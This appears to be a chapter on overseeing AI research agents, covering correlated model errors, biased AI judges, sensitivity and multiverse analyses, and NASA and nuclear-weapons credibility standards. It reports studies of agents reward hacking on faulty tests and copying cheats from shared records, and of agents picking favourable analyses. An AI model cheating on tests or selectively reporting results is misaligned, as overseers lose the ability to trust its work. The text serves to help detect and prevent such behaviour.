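Averaging the estimates of several models reduces the part of each error that is unique to one model but leaves the part they share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models is only as accurate as averaging about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models can do better than 2 independent ones. For example, if a single estimate is typically off by 10 units, the average of ten independent estimates is off by about 3.2. With the correlated models it is off by about 7.4, and even a thousand of them would not bring it below 7.

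Even a weak correlation matters when there are many models. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler examined how well 24 climate models reproduced the climate of the twentieth century and found that the models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. The formula gives the same result for 24 models with an average correlation of just 0.09.

The formula requires a value for r, and measuring errors requires the correct answers. An overseer therefore has to estimate r on problems with known answers and assume that it is similar on the open question. It may well be higher there, because open questions are often the ones that everyone finds difficult for the same reason.

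### Shared errors in language models

Language models can make the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same public text, use similar methods, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share errors, using more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

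Models from the same company shared more errors, but using models from different companies only partly solved the problem. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, size and design.

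Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because test writers usually make one wrong option more plausible than the others. This hardly matters to an overseer, since agreement on a wrong answer is just as misleading when the question caused it as when the models share an ancestor.

A small example shows the effect of the 60 percent figure, which is not the r in the formula. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated and they choose wrong options at random, only 2 percent of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that they choose the same wrong option on 60 percent of those. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 70 and give the same wrong answer on 6, so 8 percent of their shared answers are wrong. That is still better than the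 20 percent error rate of either model alone, but it is four times the rate an overseer who assumed independence would expect.

Shared errors also affect AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. If a judge makes the same error as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

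Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will, even if independent, be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. The adjustment therefore counts only agreement beyond that level:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

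If the two models matched on 91 percent of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a larger model from Meta 67 percent of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and Meta's model scored 51 percent. Keeping models from judging their own work is therefore not enough to make them impartial judges.

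Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. Both papers used multiple-choice questions and models that are now nearly two years old or older, so their exact figures may not apply to current research agents. But if the trend has continued, agreement between today's best models adds the least evidence that a result is correct.

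### Agents that copy each other

Models can also become less independent while they work, by reading each other's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited code that treated particular test inputs as special cases and required agents to report any task they could not complete, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating.

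In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. An overseer who looked only at the final submissions would have seen a team agree almost unanimously on code that broke the rules.

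Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. This time the record did not label any code as accepted. Even so, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection if other agents could still read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

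Warnings from honest agents were more effective, especially early ones. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82 percent did when the record labelled it as accepted. A single agent's honest check can therefore be more useful than many agents' agreement, if the others read it in time.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and all used programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other research. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The same problem arises without cheating when an agent adopts an honest mistake from a shared record, because its matching result adds no evidence.

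### Making AI checks more independent

The simplest precaution is to keep agents apart until each has submitted its answer. They can discuss their results afterwards if the overseer keeps the original answers and counts only those as separate evidence. The agents also need to work from the original question. Eigner and colleagues require each checking tool to restate the claim from the author's frozen wording, never from another tool's code, because otherwise one misreading would spread to all of them. They add that agreement between AI systems is not evidence that any of them has read the claim correctly.

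Using models from different developers helps a little, but using different kinds of evidence should help more. A formal proof, a numerical calculation and a laboratory measurement share fewer sources of error than three language models reading the same paper. Eigner and colleagues recommend combining tools that people trust for different reasons, although they acknowledge that they are assuming the tools will fail in different ways. Studies by similar agents may also share errors, which is a concern for a safety assessment that combines many of them.

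An overseer should also choose a second checker for its ability to catch errors the first one misses. Suppose the first checker misses 10 percent of the errors in a batch of papers. A second checker that also misses 10 percent overall, but misses half of the errors the first one missed, leaves 5 percent undetected. One that misses 20 percent, independently of the first, leaves only 2 percent, so it is the better choice despite its worse individual score. Planting errors is a practical way to measure how many errors both checkers miss, because the tester knows which ones each checker missed.

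### When disagreement is more informative

If two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. This is true whether or not the models are independent, so an overseer can rely on disagreement as evidence of an error without knowing how the models are related.

Disagreement also shows where to look for faults. Several times, Hatton and Roberts reported an obvious discrepancy to the developers of a seismic package. Each time, the developers found a fault in their code, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. All of these faults had been there for some time, even though the companies had quality systems and written testing policies.

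Comparing the models' answers can save the overseer work. The two models that are each right 80 percent of the time disagree on 24 of the 100 questions. Checking those 24 answers by hand catches 14 of the first model's 20 errors, whereas checking 24 answers at random would catch about five. Both models made the other six errors in the same way, so comparing their answers does not reveal them, and the overseer needs a different kind of check for those.

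On a fuzzy task, two agents may disagree even though neither has made a mistake. Researchers who analyse the same data often reach different conclusions because they make different but defensible choices, such as how to define a variable or which cases to exclude. The disagreement is useful because it shows that the result depends on a choice that might not have been apparent from a single report.

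## How far a result depends on the choices behind it

Comparing the work of separate analysts reveals only the choices on which they happened to differ. An overseer can instead run a sensitivity analysis, which means deliberately changing the inputs, assumptions or methods and measuring how far the result changes.

### Which input causes the uncertainty

An uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain a result is, and a sensitivity analysis estimates how much of that uncertainty comes from each input. Suppose the cup of coffee cools at a rate somewhere between 8 and 12 percent per minute and starts between 78 and 82 degrees above room temperature. An uncertainty analysis would show that after ten minutes it could be anywhere from 23.5 to 36.8 degrees warmer than the room. A simple sensitivity analysis would change one input at a time. Changing the rate moves the answer by about 12 degrees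 and changing the starting temperature moves it by 1.5, so the experimenter can reduce the uncertainty most by measuring the rate more carefully.

The models in an intercomparison may differ in hundreds of ways. Sensitivity analysis changes a single model in known ways, so the analyst can trace each difference in the results to its cause. It can also expose mistakes. If the predicted temperature depended strongly on the colour of the cup, which should be irrelevant, the programmer would have good reason to look for a bug.

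### Local and global methods

A local method starts from one set of values and changes one input at a time while the others stay fixed. A global method varies all the inputs together across their plausible ranges. Local methods work well for linear models, in which a change in one input always has the same effect. In other models, the effect of one input may depend on the value of another, and a local method can miss this completely.

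The usual global measures are the Sobol' indices, which *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes as the recommended practice. They divide up the variance of the output, a measure of how widely it spreads. Each input Xᵢ has two indices:

- First-order index: Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)
- Total index: Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

Here Y is the output, E is an average and V is a variance. The first-order index is the share of Y's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xᵢ. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except Xᵢ, so it includes the effects Xᵢ has only in combination with other inputs.

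In the model Y = X₁ + X₁X₂, the inputs are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each term adds 1 to the variance of Y, so the variance is 2.

- For a known X₁, the average of Y is X₁, which has a variance of 1. So S₁ = 1/2.
- For a known X₂, the average of Y is always 0. So S₂ = 0.
- For a known X₂, the variance of Y is (1 + X₂)², which averages 2. So T₁ = 2/2 = 1.
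- For a known X₁, the variance of Y is X₁², which averages 1. So T₂ = 1/2.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Effect of moving it alone from −1 to 1, with the other at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5 | 1 | Y rises from −1 to 1 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The local test in the last column shows no effect of X₂ because the model multiplies X₂ by X₁, which is 0 at the starting point. If X₁ were 2, the same change in X₂ would move Y from 0 to 4. An analyst who trusted the local test and fixed X₂ at 0 would report a variance of 1, half the true value. The first-order index of X₂ is also 0, so it misses the effect too. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) therefore counts an input as non-influential only if its total index is close to zero.

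Local methods also leave most combinations of inputs untested. With ten inputs, the possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube, and all the points an analyst can reach from the centre by changing one input at a time lie within a sphere that takes up 0.25 percent of the cube's volume. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and reviews 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. It concludes that 42 percent of them failed the elementary requirement to explore the inputs properly. About a third of the papers changed one input at a time, although only about 7 percent used a clearly linear model. Another 24 papers contained an uncertainty analysis but no sensitivity analysis.

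This is partly habit and partly because one-at-a-time results are easier to interpret. Saltelli and colleagues also suspect that some modellers avoid a proper analysis because it may show a range of outcomes too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned the model.

### From inputs to decisions

Analysts also make decisions that can't be expressed as a single number, such as whom to exclude, how to define the outcome and which other factors to control for. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, the analyst lists the defensible options for each decision and runs every combination. Five decisions with three options each give 243 combinations, or specifications, whereas changing one decision at a time from a single starting point would cover only 11. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one,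 so readers can see which choices go with high or low estimates.

Different experts would draw up that list differently. Many-analyst studies avoid the need for one by giving many teams the same data and question and letting each make its own decisions. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams' estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from 11 percent lower than light-skinned players' odds to nearly three times as high, with a median of 31 percent higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither the teams' expertise, nor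 their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained the differences in their results.

In a 2020 study led by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, 70 teams analysed the same brain scans of 108 people and tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about which regions are active during a decision. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6 percent for some hypotheses to 84 percent for another. For one hypothesis, 37 percent answered yes, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed about 47 percent of the time.

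Teams sometimes agree more than this. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed measurements of brain activity made with light, and at least 80 percent of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

It can also be hard to find out why teams reach different results. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative, 17 percent were significantly positive, and most of the rest were not significantly different from zero. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) notes that the differences the organisers had identified between teams explained only 2.6 percent of the variation.

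### Many AI analysts on one dataset

Human many-analyst studies are expensive. One in finance took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated its design with 150 Claude agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. Each agent received ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the American stock market and estimated six trends, such as the change in trading volume.

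Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it rose by 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found it fell by 4.6 percent. Both can be right, because the price of a share rose over the period. The choice of measure accounted for 95 percent of the variation between agents on that question. On market efficiency, the typical estimate changed from −0.6 to +1.6 percent a year depending on whether agents kept or dropped the sign of a correlation, a purely computational choice. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of results.

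Agents also reach different results when nobody intends them to. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that models gave different results even with identical prompts and settings. It recommends running an analysis many times, using models from at least two providers. The study let models write code only once, without seeing and correcting their errors, so it may overstate the problem for current agents.

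The prompt has a large effect too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the one on red cards, and fixed in advance which quantity the agents had to estimate. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, while others told the agent to find the strongest evidence for it. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extremes, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected 57 percent of the analyses from the most aggressive prompt, compared with 23 percent from a neutral one. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

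Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an AI agent a belief can be enough to change its results. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. On the question about immigration and support for welfare, the average gap between the results of agents with opposing beliefs was 72 percent as large as the gap between those of human teams with opposing views. Of the 160 final reports, 86 percent passed a review by another AI system. A majority of human reviewers accepted 31 of the 40 reports in a sample.

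These agents worked in ten rounds, trying ten specifications in each, and then chose one of the 100 to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged later. When a simple analysis showed that immigration slightly reduced support for welfare, an agent with anti-immigration views took this as evidence, while one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and added more controls. The long search, with results visible after every round, may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues.

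### Re-analysing published papers

Additional agents mostly rediscover the same choices, so Gao and Xiao had a single agent list the options for a published paper. A second agent rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone saw a result, a third ran the resulting specifications, and a fourth reviewed the code. For ten papers from a leading management journal, the process cost 28 to 96 dollars per paper. After reproducing every paper's main estimate, the agents counted the specifications that gave a statistically significant effect with the published sign. The share ranged from zero in two papers to 78 percent for one outcome in another.

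In one of the ten papers, the conclusion held in 58 percent of the specifications that used the paper's definition of the outcome, but in only 2 percent of those that used an alternative. A reader who accepts the conclusion therefore has to accept that definition.

A larger study by the same two researchers, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), covers 324 finance papers and 62,409 specifications. On average, 68 percent of a claim's specifications kept the published sign, but only 25 percent were also statistically significant. For 16 percent of the claims, a single choice decided the outcome. The agents also identified the choices that most threatened each claim, and the papers did not discuss 42 percent of them.

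The low average partly reflects the difficulty of rebuilding old data. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers and reproduced 42 percent of the main estimates. On average, 41 percent of specifications supported a reproduced claim, compared with 14 percent for the other claims. Support also fell as specifications departed further from the original analysis. Among reproduced claims whose original specification the agents could identify, that specification supported the claim in 81 percent of cases. Specifications with one choice changed supported it in 64 percent of cases, and those with three or more changed did so in 47 percent.

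Gao and Xiao do not conclude that the other claims are false, because a true effect can lose statistical significance when an alternative measure adds noise. They also warn that if referees expect a result to survive every check, authors may report only the checks it passes.

### Changing something that should matter

A multiverse analysis varies choices that ideally would not affect the conclusion, whereas a perturbation test changes something that should affect the result and checks that it does. In the fidelity audit by Eigner and colleagues, if a check still passes after the auditor changes such an item, the check did not use that item.

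The faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier requires n to be at least 3 but also, by mistake, below 3. No number meets both conditions, so the proof is trivial. If an auditor changes "aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ" to "aⁿ + bⁿ equals cⁿ", the same proof still passes, which exposes the fault. But if the auditor changes "n is at least 3" to "n is at least 2", the proof fails, as it would for a sound statement, because 2 meets both conditions and 3² + 4² = 5². Passing one perturbation test is therefore weak evidence that a statement is sound.

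Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any connection with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported opposing effects, and the gap between them was 40 percent as large as with the real data. The shuffled data contained no real effect, so the gap must have come from the agents' choices. An overseer can test any research agent this way by shuffling the data and checking whether the agent still reports a discovery.

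### Stable results can be wrong

*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that a multiverse analysis assumes every specification in it is correct. If they all share a mistake, the result can be stable and still wrong. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes agents that tried to reproduce a published study of survey data. In one of the files, 999,996 in the income column meant that the person had not answered. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people did not answer and the others earn 40,000 on average. Treating the code as a real income would raise the average to about 49,600. If every specification starts from that column, changing the control variables or the statistical model will not reveal the error.

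Neither the paper nor its supplement explained how its authors had handled this code or made three other decisions about the sample. As a result, the agents' samples differed by up to about 1,000 people. The authors' archived analysis code settled all four questions, so access to the original code can be more useful than many additional runs.

The list of options may also leave out the choice that matters most. In the trading experiment, all 150 agents estimated a trend over the whole period, while 58 percent of the human teams in the original study had used a method based on relative changes. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to estimate a trend. Gao and Xiao also gave the task to 35 OpenAI agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. Their estimates of the change in volume were much closer together than those of the Claude agents. Someone who had run only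 the OpenAI agents could have concluded that the result was robust, without learning that measuring volume in dollars reverses its sign.

Balaji and colleagues try to reduce such omissions by extracting the decisions from the analysts' code without a predefined list. They look especially for "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the written report. When Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into fixed categories, about a third of the 1,120 items did not fit any of them. Reading the code solves this problem for decisions that at least one analyst made, but it cannot find options that nobody tried.

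Adding every conceivable option is not a solution either. Suppose a claim holds in 90 of 100 sound specifications. Adding one poor way of measuring the outcome doubles the number of specifications to 200. If the claim holds in only 10 of the new ones, its support falls from 90 to 50 percent. The percentage therefore depends partly on how strictly someone chose the options. In the study of ten management papers, an AI agent rated a third of the 1,857 options "questionable", and in three papers it rated the authors' own main choice invalid. Experts in those fields might well disagree with some of these ratings, so they need to see the list of options as well as the percentage.

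### Choosing the favourable analysis

Cheap analyses help an overseer test a result, but they are just as useful to someone who wants a particular answer. On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that had passed an AI review, and 71 percent of them gave a negative estimate. Someone who wanted a positive estimate would have an 82 percent chance of finding at least one among five specifications drawn at random. An agent can try about 100 specifications in around 15 minutes for $1.68. Reviewers would probably accept the chosen analysis, because it need not contain any errors.

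To detect such selection, they propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of two shares: analyses with a result at or below the reported one, and analyses with a result at or above it

If 15 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as low as the reported one, m is 0.03. A p-value instead measures how often chance in the data would produce a result this extreme if the analysis stayed fixed. For typical analyses, 5 percent of m-values should be below 0.05. The share was 13.5 percent among the human teams' analyses of the immigration question, and 40 percent among those that found a statistically significant effect. Among the agents' own significant analyses, it was 17 percent.

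A low m-value is a reason to look more closely at an analysis, but it does not show that the analysis is wrong. If most agents mistook 999,996 for an income, the one analyst who recognized it as a code might get the most unusual result. The m-value also depends on which agents, prompts and reviewers produced the comparison set, although Miao and colleagues got similar values when they rebuilt their set with an OpenAI model.

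Selective reporting is easier to prevent than to detect afterwards. From a final report alone, an overseer cannot tell whether an agent ran one analysis or reported the most favourable of a hundred. Analysts can fix their main specification before they see any results, and Bertran and colleagues want them to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. Agents can also record every analysis they try, which human researchers rarely do. The record should include repeated runs of the same code, because an agent can also try several random seeds and report only the most favourable result.

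## How much testing a given use demands

An overseer can always add another known-answer test, comparison or sensitivity analysis, so they have to decide when the evidence is sufficient. How much they need depends on what they will do with the result. A rough estimate that a bridge can carry ten tonnes is good enough for a cyclist, but the driver of a nine-tonne lorry needs to know how far off the estimate could be.

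### Adequacy for purpose

A model is adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a given way, in given circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose. For example, a storm surge model may be adequate for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predicting whether the sea will pass a dangerous level at certain places in the next 48 hours. The same model could be inadequate for a planner estimating how high surges will be in 2080, or for a trainee who sets it up wrongly. Computational reliabilism requires a reliable process, while adequacy for purpose also depends on who uses the process and what for.

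A model can be adequate without being true. A street map treats the ground as flat, which is false but harmless to someone looking for the station. A perfectly true model can be inadequate if, for example, it takes three days to compute tomorrow's weather.

A model can be accurate on average and still be inadequate for a particular use. Suppose a town needs forecasts of its river's level that are accurate to within 30 centimetres on flood days. Model A is off by 5 centimetres on 98 days out of 100, but by a metre on the two days when the river floods. Model B is off by 20 centimetres every day. Model A's average error is much lower, at 6.9 centimetres, but only Model B is adequate for flood warnings.

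Climate scientists made a similar judgement about models in the sixth round of their model intercomparison project. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists several obstacles to establishing that a model is adequate, including opacity and a shortage of observations. Another is that testers often cannot judge one part of a model separately from the rest. A large error in one part may be harmless if another part reliably cancels it.

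### Tested range and range of use

A model's tested range is the set of conditions in which people have compared it with reliable answers, and its range of use is the set in which they will rely on it. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), written for simulations that support the agency's engineering decisions, gives its top grade for validation only if the tests span the whole range in which the real system will operate.

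Tests need to cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. If engineers test a battery model only on slow charging in the heat and fast charging in the cold, they cover every temperature and speed of interest but miss fast charging in the heat, which may be the most dangerous combination.

People often have to rely on a model outside its tested range, and one of the best reasons to trust it there is that it rests on a well-established law. No spacecraft had visited Pluto before 2015, but navigators could trust their calculations because the same laws had already predicted the paths of planets, comets and other probes. Engineers can also test a system's parts in the new conditions when they cannot test the whole.

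Tests on a similar system usually provide weaker support than tests on the system itself. Modellers can test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear plant without waiting for an accident, by comparing its predictions with measurements of other materials released elsewhere. But if those places were flat and the plant is surrounded by hills, a good match is only weak evidence that the model will work at the plant.

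A large margin for error can make up for some doubt about a model's accuracy. If a decision would stay the same even with five times the largest error seen in testing, the overseer does not need to know exactly how accurate the model is in the new conditions.

A research agent's range of use includes the subject, the length of the task, the available tools and how unusual the question is. If no law or theory connects a new question to tested ones, an overseer can still test parts of the agent's work on it, such as the code or measurements, or use the result only where there is a large margin for error.

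### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States has had to rely on simulations outside their tested range since 1992, when it stopped explosive nuclear tests but kept its weapons. According to a 2009 review by the US National Academies, the directors of three national laboratories tell the Secretary of Energy every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether tests need to resume. They base their assessments on computer simulations, records of past tests, the judgement of weapons designers, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

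The weapons gradually come to differ from the designs that the laboratories tested, because their materials age and replacement parts may differ slightly from the originals. Also, few of the old tests took place near the threshold between success and failure, where small errors in a simulation matter most.

The simulations are incomplete. Where designers lack a detailed understanding of the physics, they use four adjustable settings, or "knobs", to make the simulations match past tests. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* describes these knobs as the largest gap in scientific understanding of how the weapons explode. A simulation adjusted to match a past test may not match a weapon that has since changed.

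### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). They divide the explosion into a sequence of critical steps and find the threshold that each step must pass for the weapon to work. For each step they estimate the margin M, the distance between the expected value and the threshold, and the uncertainty U in both values.

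The National Academies give the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, with a variation of up to 5 volts between detonators. Engineers design a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The ratio of margin to uncertainty is

M / U = (150 − 100) / (10 + 5) = 3.3

If the estimates are right, the weakest firing system supplies 140 volts and the most demanding detonator needs only 105. Any ratio above 1 leaves such a gap, but the laboratories want ratios well above 1 because their estimates of U may be wrong.

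The ratio depends on how people define its terms. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed the method in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They subtract the uncertainty before calculating the margin, which would give the same detonator a margin of 35 volts and a ratio of 2.3. The National Academies found that the laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread, or two. If 15 volts were one standard deviation, using two would halve the ratio from 3.3 to 1.7.

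Eardley and colleagues note that the ratio a machine needs depends on its use, since a helicopter engine must be more reliable than a car engine. The required ratio also depends on how often extreme values occur. Suppose the expected value exceeds the threshold by three times U. If the values are normally distributed with standard deviation U, the component fails about once in 740 uses. But if the distribution has long tails, extreme values may be common even though half the values lie within U of the expected one. Under the Lorentzian, a standard long-tailed distribution, the component fails about once in ten uses. The laboratories rarely had enough test data to tell which distribution applied.

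The National Academies called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) "sound and valuable", partly because it helps designers track how a weapon changes with age. But they found that the weapons laboratories had concentrated on sensitivity analysis, which misses errors caused by physics the simulation leaves out. A simulation with such errors may also give wrong estimates of how sensitive the weapon is to each input.

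The same percentage can also describe two different risks. In one of the National Academies' examples, 90 percent of devices work and the rest fail because of manufacturing variations. In another, the devices are practically identical, and there is a 90 percent chance that they all work and a 10 percent chance that none do. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent in the first example but leaves it at 90 percent in the second. Asking a research agent for a second paper resembles the second example if both papers rely on the same doubtful assumption.

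The National Academies concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was close enough to tested ones. They admitted it was unclear how to measure closeness, so the decision would depend heavily on expert judgement.

Eardley and colleagues suggest checking that judgement against the experts' record. From informal conversations, they estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 US nuclear tests, or 2 percent, confounded their planners. They contrast this with NASA's former claim that the chance of a fatal space shuttle crash was one in 100,000, when the actual rate was between one and two in 100. Overseers could keep a similar record for research agents by counting how often results that reviewers accepted later proved wrong.

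### Grading the evidence

NASA's standard for simulations grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Users first rate, on five-point scales, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision could be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. A simulation is a clear candidate for meeting the whole standard if it is the only evidence and an error could cause even a minor injury. If managers have ample data from the real system in its real environment, they need to consider the standard only when an error could be catastrophic.

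NASA then grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on 11 factors, five about how people developed the simulation and six about how they used it. For validation, a simulation can get a 2 if its key results match measurements from a similar system. A 3 requires measurements from the real system in a representative environment, and a 4 requires measurements from the real system in its actual operating environment. Other factors cover the sources of the data, the uncertainty of the results and the independence of the reviewers.

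The standard warns against combining these grades. A simulation with a 4 on ten factors and a 0 for validation would average 3.6, even though there would be too little evidence that it matched the world at all. It is more useful to compare each grade with what the use requires, since a 2 is too low for a use that requires 3 but more than enough for one that requires 1. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, builds this distinction between grade and requirement into its scale.

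Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three weapons laboratories, developed a similar scale called the Predictive Capability Maturity Model. It rates a simulation at one of four levels, from 0 to 3, on each of six elements: representation of the object's shape, representation of the physics, checks of the code, checks of the numerical error, validation, and analysis of uncertainty and sensitivity. The lowest level suits exploratory studies, and the highest suits decisions that rest mainly on the simulation, such as certifying a product.

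### A scale for AI-produced research

NASA's (2026) guidance on applying its standard to AI works best for models that predict how a physical system will respond. Assessors examine where the training data came from, whether it includes abnormal conditions, and how well the model does on separate data. NASA expects the standard to apply less to tools, such as chatbots, that only support the work. A research agent may fall into both categories, since it can build a predictive model and also decide which question to ask and how to interpret the answer.

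Ding and colleagues rank the checks on such agents' work in eight tiers. Formal verifiers such as Lean are at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical measurements. The bottom three tiers are human judgement, weak signals and a model's own opinion. The ranking is useful, but the highest-ranked check available may not answer the overseer's question. For example, a formal proof that a program solves its equations correctly does not show that a battery will last ten years.

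Ding and colleagues audited 24 research systems and found public code far more often than the records needed to reproduce a run. They found an explanation of how the reported results were selected for 16 systems, and a description of any method for checking that a finding was new for 9. They did not try to run the released code, so the audit does not show how many results could be reproduced.

Nine of the systems used their results to choose the next step. In seven, that choice was based on the system's own score or another internal signal, and for an eighth the only evidence was the developers' own account. In the ninth, CAMEO, a materials-research system that predates language-model agents, physical measurements determined the next experiment. A system that relies on its own score can keep improving at something that has little to do with the scientific question.

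A scale for AI-produced research could use this ranking of checks for one factor and, like NASA, grade the others separately. It would need at least six factors:

| Factor | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match between claim and check | Nobody has compared them | An independent reader confirms that the check covers the claim |
| Check on the result | The model's own opinion | A formal proof for mathematics, or direct measurement for a physical claim |
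| Record of the work | A final report | Code, data, seeds and a log of every attempt |
| Sensitivity to choices | One analysis | The same result from a wide range of defensible analyses |
| Closeness to tested work | A new kind of question | Many correct answers to similar questions by the same version of the agent |
| Independence of review | Another copy of the same model | Reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes |

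The overseer should set the required grade for each factor before seeing the result, or they may be tempted to lower the standard for a finding they like. The levels also need precise definitions. When a second person classified ten of the systems in Ding and colleagues' audit, their labels matched the original ones 90 percent of the time for released materials but only half the time for autonomy. The second person had read only the abstracts, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

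### One finding, three uses

Suppose a research agent analyses laboratory data and reports that a new charging schedule cuts the charging time of an electric car's battery from 60 minutes to 45 without wearing it out too soon. The data come from tests at temperatures between 20 and 30 degrees Celsius.

A laboratory might use this finding only to choose its next experiment. If the experiment costs $10,000 and a working schedule would be worth $200,000, the experiment is worth running as long as the finding has more than a 5 percent chance of being right. *What is an Adequate Model?* (Weil, 1983) contrasts reasoning like this, which starts from a decision, with general measures of how well a model fits historical data. For this decision, the laboratory needs little more than a quick check of the code and some evidence that the agent's suggestions succeed more often than the laboratory's other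 options.

Research ideas that sound impressive still need testing. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which experts rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. When researchers carried out ideas of both kinds in a follow-up study, the ones rated highly novel did not hold up.

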